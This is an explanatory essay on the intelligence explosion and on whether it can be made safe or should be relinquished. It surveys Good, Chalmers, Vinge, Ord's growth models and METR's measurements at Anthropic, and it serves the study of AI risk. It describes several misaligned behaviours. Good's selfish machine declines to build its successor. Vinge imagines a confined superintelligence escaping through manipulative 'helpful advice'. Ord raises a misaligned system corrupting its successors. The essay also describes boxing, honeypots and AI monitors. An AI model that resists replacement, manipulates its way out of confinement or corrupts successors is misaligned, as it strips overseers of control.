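# Can an intelligence explosion be made safe by design, or should the technology be relinquished?

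## What do "intelligence explosion", "safe by design" and "relinquishment" mean?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that occurs when AI systems design more capable AI systems, which do the same in turn. The idea in this form goes back to an article by the statistician I. J. Good (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

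People often leave out that proviso when they quote the passage, an omission criticized in a Gizmodo article. It should be kept because Good wanted the machine itself to supply the method of control, but somebody would have to make it docile first, before its advice was available. He had already considered this difficulty in a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. There, Good (1959) foresaw either Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, and thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) proposed that sooner or later there should be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He also noticed that a selfish machine might decline to design a better one to replace it, and suggested letting it improve itself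 instead, for example by growing larger. He still did not want to hold back, and his 1965 article opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

Current writers call such a machine a superintelligence, meaning a system that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. They call the feedback loop, in which each AI system helps to build a better successor, recursive self-improvement. There is less agreement on how much human help the loop may include. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a working group at an AI safety event in October 2026 that soon found it needed a clearer definition. If the term covers a loop in which people still do some of the steps while AI systems speed up the rest, such a loop seems to exist already. At a later stage, the AI system does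 all the work and people only supply hardware or approve each step. Conitzer worries that people would keep approving steps they no longer understood. The broad sense of the term, with or without human help, fits what AI companies have now begun to pursue. It also makes the generation time important, which is how long one trip around the loop takes.

### The argument in premises

Good gave his reasoning in a few sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took it apart to see what an opponent would have to deny. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

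1. Before long, somebody will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore AI++ will arrive before too long.

Each line holds only "absent defeaters", which means roughly that nothing prevents the designers from using their abilities. The timescales are deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades.

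Chalmers gives two arguments that human-level AI will come. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to emulate a machine. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do so faster. The step from AI to AI+ depends on what he calls an extendible method, meaning one that its users can easily improve. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, whereas machine learning probably is, since whoever trains a human-level system can soon improve the algorithm or train for longer.

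The argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ comes from Good. Suppose that the first AI+ exceeds its creator by some ratio, and that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Then the new system can build one that exceeds it by the same ratio, and so on. If superintelligence takes a hundredfold increase and each generation adds 10 per cent, 49 generations are enough. Chalmers calls the assumption about proportionate gains the proportionality thesis, and the argument depends on it. If a 10 per cent gain yields only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point, however many generations follow. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replies that small differences in design ability can produce very large differences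 in what gets designed, as between Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, and an average person. This comparison between two humans gives little support to a claim about the fortieth generation of machines.

He does not rely on intelligence being a single measurable thing, an idea many psychologists doubt. His argument works for any capacity, such as his example of programming ability, if having more of it makes a system better at building systems that have it and also improves other capacities.

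Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, such as people losing the wish to build AI or somebody actively preventing it. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely to stop an explosion, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any. A decision to give up the technology would count as a defeater, so it would not refute his argument.

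### Butler and Vinge

Both the fear of self-advancing machines and the idea of getting rid of them are older than computers. Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* described a people who grew afraid of their machines and destroyed them. The earliest part he wrote was an article called "Darwin among the Machines", which the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on 13 June 1863. In it, Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life beside the animals and plants, in which usefulness to humans takes the place of natural selection. In the novel, an Erewhonian writer argues that the fact that machines have little consciousness now does not guarantee that they will stay that way, because a mollusc has little consciousness either and machines advance far faster than animals do.

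It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant it. Sci Phi Journal, a science fiction magazine, calls the novel a scathing satire of Victorian morals and traces the name of the "Butlerian Jihad", the crusade against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune*, to Butler. Still, the proposal has continued to attract attention. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy (2015) think that Butler's call for "war to the death" against machines may be the earliest proposed response to the risk. Turing came to the same fear in a different way in 1951. In a passage quoted by Muehlhauser (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he expected thinking machines to surpass people before long and to take control at some stage.

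The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the question to futurists in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He wrote that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

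Vinge called the event the Singularity because existing models of the world would stop working after it. Futurists, including Ray Kurzweil in a popular 2005 book, have since used the word for the period of change that follows an intelligence explosion. In mathematics, the word means growth without limit in finite time. That is a much stronger claim, and Chalmers accepts that the known laws of physics rule it out.

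Vinge rejected the obvious remedies in a section titled "Can the Singularity be Avoided?" He argued that laws against such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first, since every advance in automation brings a military or economic advantage. He thought confinement would fail too, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years, as the prisoners experienced time, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that set them free. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He thought people could still choose the initial conditions, as a small push may steer an avalanche, but admitted that nobody might know which push was right.

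### What a company or a state could do

Most later proposals take up one of the remedies that Vinge dismissed. Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted them into constraints inside the system, constraints outside it, and actions by society. (They use "AGI", artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of domains.) The distinctions are easier to see in the case of a company whose AI system already does much of its research, and which plans to let the system design and train its own successor next week.

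To make the process safe by design, the company has to build goals and limits into the system that keep the outcome acceptable to humans and that hold for every successor. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its designers, or humanity, want. One approach to it is value learning, in which the system works out what people want from what they do instead of following rules written in advance. Another is formal verification, in which the system must prove mathematically that a redesign leaves its goals intact before carrying it out. The company might also give the system easily satisfied goals, so that it gains little by seizing resources. Sotala and Yampolskiy judge value learning the most reliable approach in the long run, if anyone can make it work. They call formal verification the only way to be highly confident that a system is safe, but grant that a proof about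 "respecting human values" may be impossible.

The company could have the AI system do some of this work, an approach called automated alignment research that closely resembles Good's proviso. This approach has the same problem of order, because the company must be able to trust the first system that does the research.

External constraints limit what the system can reach without changing its goals. The company runs the design work on machines with no outside connection and puts the successor in a simulated world before releasing it. It mixes in questions whose answers it already knows, and it leaves resources the system might want in forbidden places to see whether the system goes after them. It might also use other AI systems to monitor the system. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, most writers agree that such measures can gain time with less advanced systems but are useless against a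 true superintelligence. A completely sealed system would also be of no use, because nobody could observe it.

Even if the company does all this well, a rival may do none of it. According to the survey, nearly all systems must be safe, or something must stop the others from doing great harm. Safety therefore also depends on the rest of society.

One response is to do nothing, which means the company goes ahead next week and the state does not intervene. Some people defend this because they think such systems are too distant to worry about, others because they think the risk is small, and a few because they think human extinction would not matter.

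A state that prefers integration lets the company go ahead but prepares the law so that powerful AI systems benefit from trading with people and respecting their property. Sotala and Yampolskiy are doubtful. They cite Britain's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924 because a wage low enough to keep them employed no longer covered their feed. Property law would also have to be enforced against systems more intelligent than the police, which would require building trustworthy AI systems first.

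Under regulation, the company submits its plan to a review board, which may approve it, attach conditions or refuse. The state may also fund safety research. Combining the two gives differential technological development, a policy of speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. Other proposals would instead enhance people, by linking brains to computers or copying minds into them, so that humans could keep up with the successor.

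Relinquishment means deciding not to develop a technology or pursue the knowledge behind it. In the imagined case, the company would cancel the project, or the state would outlaw all such projects and perhaps limit the computing hardware they need. Bill Joy made the best-known case for relinquishment in 2000. Kurzweil answered with a narrower version, fine-grained relinquishment, which gives up particular dangerous applications while work in the rest of the field continues. Under Kurzweil's version, the company might keep its system for medical research and agree never to let it design a successor.

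Sotala and Yampolskiy support regulation, despite many doubts about whether it can work, but they do not consider relinquishment viable. They argue that no general-purpose technology of this sort has ever been given up for good, and they see no theoretical reason to expect that to change. They recommend research into safe design as the main solution, and one of them worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which existed to study safe design. That affiliation does not make their judgement wrong. They also wrote in 2015, when hardly anyone outside a small circle wanted to stop developing the technology.

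Since then much of the argument has moved to milder measures. A pause stops development for a time, while a slowdown limits its pace, for example if the company agrees to build no more than one successor a year. In principle a pause differs from relinquishment because it ends, but whether and when it ends depends on the conditions for resuming. The working group that Conitzer joined in 2026 was asked to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. Some were fairly concrete, such as reducing weaknesses in computer security, and a pause on those terms might last a few years. Others required a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI systems with what is good for humanity, and nobody can say when that will be achieved. One person assigned to the group declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list.

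## How fast could self-improvement run, and how much time would it leave for correction?

A board's review, a test in a simulated world or a pause helps only if people can finish it before the next system arrives. Engineers have mostly made dangerous machines safer by building one, finding out how it fails, and changing the design before building many more. With self-improving AI, how long they have to do this depends on how quickly each system produces the next.

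The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out what could go wrong when the self-improvement loop speeds up. Capabilities would probably grow faster relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to respond. Each release would bring a larger jump, so nobody would get to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A lead of a few months over a rival would become a much wider gap in capability, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. He also worries that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Slowing the loop would directly ease the first three problems. It would help less with the last because it wouldn't undo the corruption, though investigators would have longer to notice it.

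### A law of growth

Let A stand for some measure of an AI system's capability. The usual model makes the speed at which A rises depend on A itself:

dA/dt = k × A^r

The constant k sets the pace, and r measures how strongly present capability feeds back into progress. If r equals 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress, and A grows exponentially. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, and A grows more slowly than any exponential. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, and A grows hyperbolically, rising without limit as it nears a definite date. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

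The effect on a safety review is easy to work out. Suppose that k is 1 a year, A starts at 1, and a review takes six months. With r = 1, capability rises by 65 per cent during every review, whenever it begins. With r = 0.5, it rises by 56 per cent during a review that begins at once, but by only 31 per cent during one that begins after 18 months, so the reviewers' job gets easier. With r = 1.5, the solution is

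A(t) = 1/(1 − t/2)^2

with t in years. A review that begins at once now sees A rise from 1 to 1.8. One that begins after a year sees it go from 4 to 16. One that begins after 18 months ends exactly at the two-year mark, where the formula gives no finite value at all.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. Most expect the equation to stop fitting before then, just as exponential population growth stops when food runs out. But reviewers would have less time to work well before the asymptote. In the example, capability first doubles in about seven months. The doubling time falls to three and a half months after a year and to less than eight weeks after 18 months. By then, reviewers who want to report before capability doubles again must work four times as fast as they did at the start.

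### Where the exponent comes from

The number r looks arbitrary, but it can come out of a model of how research works. Ord starts from one that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, in which ideas produce further ideas with diminishing returns:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for researchers getting in each other's way, so twice as many people do less than twice as much. The exponent β, above zero, allows for ideas becoming harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. If the number of researchers stays the same, A grows more slowly than exponentially, and there is no explosion.

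Now let AI systems do the research, and let A measure how efficiently they use computing power. The amount of labour is then the available computing power C multiplied by A, because a system that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies of itself. Putting L = C × A into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With C held fixed, this has the form of the first equation, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is larger than β, that is, when the extra labour from each improvement outweighs the extra difficulty of finding the next. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.3, r is 1.5, as in the example. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.9 and growth is slower than exponential. Whether self-improvement leads to an explosion can therefore depend on β alone, which nobody has measured well for AI research.

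The model omits factors that could make self-improvement faster or slower than it predicts. Ord points out that it describes an explosion of labour, with more and cheaper copies, but no gain in intelligence as such. He regards it as something of a lower bound because the systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But the model counts computing power only as a way to run more researchers. Real AI research also uses it for experiments, so a million researchers might have to wait for the same machines.

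### Fast growth without a singularity

Growth faster than exponential need not end in a singularity, though many recent writers have treated it as if it must. Ord shows that the singularity follows only from modelling dA/dt as a power of A. If instead dA/dt = A × log A, growth outruns every exponential, yet A remains finite at every date. Starting from 2, with time in years, A reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and more than a million after three. Ord thinks this form could arise if, for example, each researcher's contribution rose slowly with the total number of researchers because they learn from one another. Kurzweil preferred the same equation, and he found it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world.

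By itself this would matter little, because few functions fall in the narrow gap between exponential and singular growth. It matters more once the model includes the time it takes to build each generation of systems. The equations so far treat progress as continuous, but a company has to design, train and deploy a system before that system can help build the next. Each such step adds a finite amount to A, so A cannot become infinite in a finite number of steps. A singularity therefore requires infinitely many generations before some date, which is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

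Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a simple case in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems take over the work that makes it double. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point the speed has doubled infinitely many times.

Ord's theorem states that growth is singular if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in capability add up to an infinite one. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, the total time is infinite, so no gain per generation, however large, will produce a singularity. If it takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total time is finite, and even gains that shrink as 1/n are enough.

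Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but it will probably soon run out of improvements unless the underlying model also changes. Better training methods take months to try out, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), considered systems that shorten the training time of their successors. According to Ord, they do not suggest that training time could be shortened indefinitely.

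A minimum generation time changes the earlier example a good deal. Suppose the company can improve its system only once every three months, and each new version adds three months' progress at the rate of the version before it. The table shows what happens during a six-month review.

| Review begins | Continuous improvement | One generation every three months |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 1 to 1.8 | 1 to 1.6 |
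| After 1 year | 4 to 16 | 2.9 to 6.1 |
| After 18 months | 16 to no finite value | 6.1 to 18 |
| After 2 years | past the asymptote | 18 to 92 |
| After 30 months | past the asymptote | 92 to about 1,700 |

There is no longer a singularity, and reviewers are much better off in the first two years. They also know that exactly two generations will appear during a review. But the steps keep growing, and by the third year capability rises eighteenfold during a single review. Reviewers who test one version in that period learn rather little about the next.

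If each generation instead improves on the last by a fixed proportion, and generation time cannot fall below some minimum, growth becomes exponential. Ord finds this plausible and describes how it could unfold. Progress begins at the exponential pace that human researchers can sustain. As AI systems take over the work, generations get shorter and growth speeds up, until generation time reaches its minimum. Growth then continues at a steady but much higher rate, and levels off as the systems approach some limit in algorithms, hardware or data. In Chalmers's argument, 49 generations that each improve by 10 per cent bring a hundredfold gain. They would take about twelve years if each generation lasted three months, and less than a year if each lasted a week.

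Outsiders seldom see generation times, the figure that matters most to reviewers. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report them, above all for the main stages of training. He also warns against reading too much into accelerating results. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next, 30 the next and so on, it would outgrow every exponential but never reach a singularity.

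### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Thorstad

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of research on AI safety, debated much of this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought past growth was a poor guide to how fast AI could improve. Evolution produced the human brain, and brains produced science, but scientists have not been able to redesign their own brains. A system that could rewrite its own design would not have this limit, and he expected it to go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in weeks or hours. In his later account, as summarized in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), an explosion occurs when effort spent on improving cognition raises the returns on further such effort.

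Hanson replied that innovation comes in many small pieces from many people, who copy and trade with one another. A team whose system had one clever idea would still need thousands of others. He expected machine intelligence to speed up the world economy enormously, perhaps until it doubled every few weeks or months, but he doubted that one project would leave the rest behind. The disagreement is partly about speed and partly about who benefits. An economy that doubles in a month would also leave governments very little time for correction, though it would contain many competing systems that could check one another. So far AI has come from large companies using vast amounts of hardware and data, which looks more like Hanson's picture than like a lone program rewriting itself. His idea that improvements must spread quickly has had less support, since companies can keep their best systems to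 themselves.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such growth would occur. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find, that progress in one part of a system runs into bottlenecks in others, that physical limits will stop hardware from improving, and that large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance. As evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, he cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

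This is good evidence that β is above zero, but weaker evidence against an explosion, which depends on whether β exceeds λ. Chip density doubled roughly twenty times over the period, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, which is only about four doublings. If each doubling in density had also doubled the supply of researchers, as it might when the researchers run on chips, the supply would have grown far faster than the number needed. Bottlenecks are the more serious objection, because factories, experiments and money did not double along with the researchers, and any of them could have limited progress.

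Thorstad's point about modest gains depends on the scale used to measure them. Progress in computer chess looks linear in Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength. But Ord notes that Elo ratings are logarithmic, and that the odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially over the same years. Since the same progress can look linear or exponential, calling growth "slow" or "explosive" means little without specifying what A measures.

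### What METR measured at Anthropic

For a long time nobody outside the companies had data on the self-improvement loop. The fullest independent study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR also studied internal data on staff numbers, computing power, the use of AI and the test scores of unreleased models.

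METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on many tests to measure overall AI capability. Since October 2025, scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to METR's assessment, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. At twice the rate, a six-month safety review spans what used to be a year of progress. At 1.3 times it spans about eight months of progress at the old rate, and at 3 times a year and a half.

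*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the scores are analysed, and was 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the lower figure may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do.

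METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the present acceleration. If that is right and the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before even without help from its models. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration.

AI still helps mainly by assisting human researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarizing METR's findings. According to McCandlish, METR concludes that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could by default accelerate further. He says METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger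 part.

Anthropic's staff believe the effect on their own work is far larger. In informal polls, users of the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, instead used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about quality.

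But if researchers really are several times as productive and the company moves only twice as fast, some other limit must be keeping much of the extra effort from speeding up progress, as the model with λ below 1 would predict. METR looked for such limits in algorithms, data and computing power and found no significant one that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It changed its view of these limits several times during the work and has little confidence in the result.

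Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The argument has some force, since helping other developers go faster would shorten the time for correction everywhere. But redaction also leaves the public dependent on METR's judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. METR also thinks the company's models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold in July, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

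The estimate may be too high. As Infobae notes, the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any comparison with that period. The estimate could also prove too low if AI systems take over more of the research. A single doubling fits several of the growth curves above, including one in which AI assistance raises progress to a new steady rate but no further.

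### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

AI can speed up research without starting an intelligence explosion. The acceleration continues by itself only if each gain in capability produces enough further research to bring the next gain at least as quickly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), one of METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper that models how AI may accelerate AI research and examines whether the feedback could be strong enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining.

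Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, estimates in an essay for the blog *Noahpinion* that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger than it is now to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to improve very quickly compared with other technologies, and to improve itself autonomously at some point. But he doubts that this will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough, because each step still faces diminishing returns.

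Much of Naam's case concerns the difference between tests and real research. OpenAI published data on how often its models complete internal research tasks without human help. They succeeded 86 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the task length at which they succeeded 80 per cent of the time was about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. METR's coding benchmark had suggested an equivalent length of about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many people in the field use as a benchmark, had forecast around 11 hours by July, 44 times OpenAI's figure. Naam concedes that the tasks differ, so the comparison is loose.

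His evidence counts against the idea that AI systems could run the whole loop today, because a system that fails one time in five on a 15-minute task will not get through a project of several months unaided. It counts much less against METR's finding, since a researcher can gain a great deal from an assistant that needs frequent correction. OpenAI's figures stop in July, while METR's include models that Anthropic finished training as late as October. The two sets of figures are compatible if the loop still depends on people, who supply the judgement and set the pace.

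Nobody knows how long that will last. In February 2026, Kwa published a simple model in which AI does 99 per cent of AI research and development by about 2032, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*. Much earlier dates circulated after the November assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He cites Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's own data and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. Such extrapolations assume that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones, which Naam has good reason to doubt. The sceptics have also made errors. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

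Researchers were already divided before these figures appeared. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers at leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI systems first become very good at programming, then handle parts of a research project and finally run whole cycles of research. They disagreed about what would happen after that and when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the companies. The company researchers see more of the technology, but they also work where belief in rapid progress is common.

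The count of 20 out of 25 does not show what AI researchers as a whole believe. The interviewers invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and found some of the participants through papers on self-improvement or personal recommendations. The participants' reasons are more useful than the totals. One professor predicted that in the final stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would try to remove people from the process by any means. In terms of the growth models, human review would then take up much of the generation time, and competition would push companies to shorten it.

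Outsiders may also start studying these systems late. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep systems capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected companies to release them to the public. Companies have an incentive not to release them, because rivals could use them to catch up and because the computing power may be worth more in research than in sales. If a company trains a new model every few months and releases only some of them, the public will be studying an older model while the company is already using newer ones.

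## Would a more intelligent machine be benevolent without being designed to be?

If greater intelligence made machines better behaved, reviewers who couldn't keep up with a self-improving system would have less to fear. A company could let each system design the next and expect the moral faults of the early ones to disappear. Safe design would be unnecessary, and relinquishing the technology would only delay a good outcome.

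### Does reason lead to morality?

Chalmers traces one version of this hope to Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion would also be a "morality explosion". David Hume held instead that an agent can use reason to learn what is true and how to get what it wants, but that its wants come from elsewhere. On this view, a system of any intelligence could have any goals. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view but isn't certain.

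If reason can overrule inherited values, as the Kantian view holds, later systems may reject whatever values their designers gave the first one. Moral behavior also need not be good for humans. Chalmers distinguishes what is good for a person, and for those the person cares about, from what is good from a neutral standpoint. He allows that there is a case for calling the wholesale replacement of humans by machines objectively good, at least if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity, and a supermoral machine might accept that case.

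The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the opposing view in its standard form, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will*. He claims that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

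Bostrom's argument depends largely on defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and Bostrom can accept this because the man could still be a brilliant planner. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to morality. Even if there are objective moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, a machine might lack the faculty needed to understand them and still plan extremely well. A Kantian can refuse to call such a machine rational, but it could still outmanoeuvre people.

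Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, and he notes that it does not show how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a commentary on his later book, points to the same limit in his replies to critics, where he appeals to stable, overwhelming final goals but claims only that somebody *could* program them. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version that is closer to practice. He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, and that people who can build a human-level AI, or can directly or indirectly build a superintelligence, can build it with any goal.

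Armstrong's thesis, if correct, defeats the claim that intelligence guarantees good values, but it gives no probability that a given company's system will have bad ones. Bostrom thinks it would probably be easier to build a machine that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. That is plausible if programmers write the goal by hand, but less so if the system learns from a vast quantity of human writing. More familiar values could also be dangerous. Chalmers would not expect humans to survive in the long run if a powerful system valued scientific progress and was merely neutral about human existence.

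### Machines that grow out of people

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil describes people gradually merging with their technology. He expects later intelligences to still belong to human civilization and to inherit its values, even when little about them is biological.

Vinge had considered a similar route, which he called intelligence amplification, in his 1993 essay. People would work ever more closely with computers, eventually through direct links to the brain, until the combination was superhuman. He thought this might be easier than pure AI and had hoped to find it clearly safer, but he became less sure. Amplifying individuals could create a sinister elite, and humans have evolved a habit of treating competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might be gentler than an amplified human mind, with its predator ancestry.

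Chalmers is more favourable to human-based AI, by which he means either an enhanced person or an emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as the brain does. Such a system would probably keep the basic values of the person it came from, and its faults would at least be familiar. Still, an emulation that values its own survival may come to care more about other emulations than about biological people. Designers might run many copies of one person or adjust a copy's values afterwards. Bostrom adds that the copying or later enhancement could accidentally corrupt the original goals. Even if everything went well, the result would be a human being with enormous power over others, which people have usually had good reason to fear.

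Chalmers thinks that people who merge with machines to match their speed will eventually have to give up the biological brain altogether. He believes that a copied mind would probably be conscious, but other philosophers hold that only living tissue can be, and nobody has a test that would settle the question. If those philosophers are right, the people who merged would not survive.

Human enhancement could probably come before pure AI only if somebody held back pure AI. In 2010 Chalmers thought that AI not based on humans might well come first, and that it would be unrealistic to deter all research on it. Events have gone that way so far, since the systems whose progress METR measured at Anthropic are trained models rather than copies of anybody's brain. A company can also train a new model in months, while a new brain implant needs surgery and years of trials. People who prefer enhancement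 to a pause would therefore need a pause in pure AI to carry it out.

A weaker form of Kurzweil's idea does apply to current systems, which learn from what people have written. Guive Assadi remarks in *The case for AI property rights* (last edited in January 2026) that AI systems do not seem to have a particularly alien culture, and that he knows of no politician whose verbal moral reasoning is as good as Claude's. This is some evidence against expecting a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi. But Assadi is judging what the models write, and a system can know human values well enough to discuss them without being guided by them. By the orthogonality thesis, making the system more intelligent need not change that.

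### Law, trade and the stronger party

Hanson thinks people worry too much about values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he asks readers to imagine having to emigrate. They would look for a country where their skills were in demand, goods were cheap and nobody robbed or killed them, and they would hardly bother with a survey of the inhabitants' values. He argues that while robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want them to be as capable as possible, provided they obey the law. Later, when robots are far superior, humans will be like pensioners choosing a country to retire to. They will have little to sell and will live on what they own, so they will need the robots to respect property.

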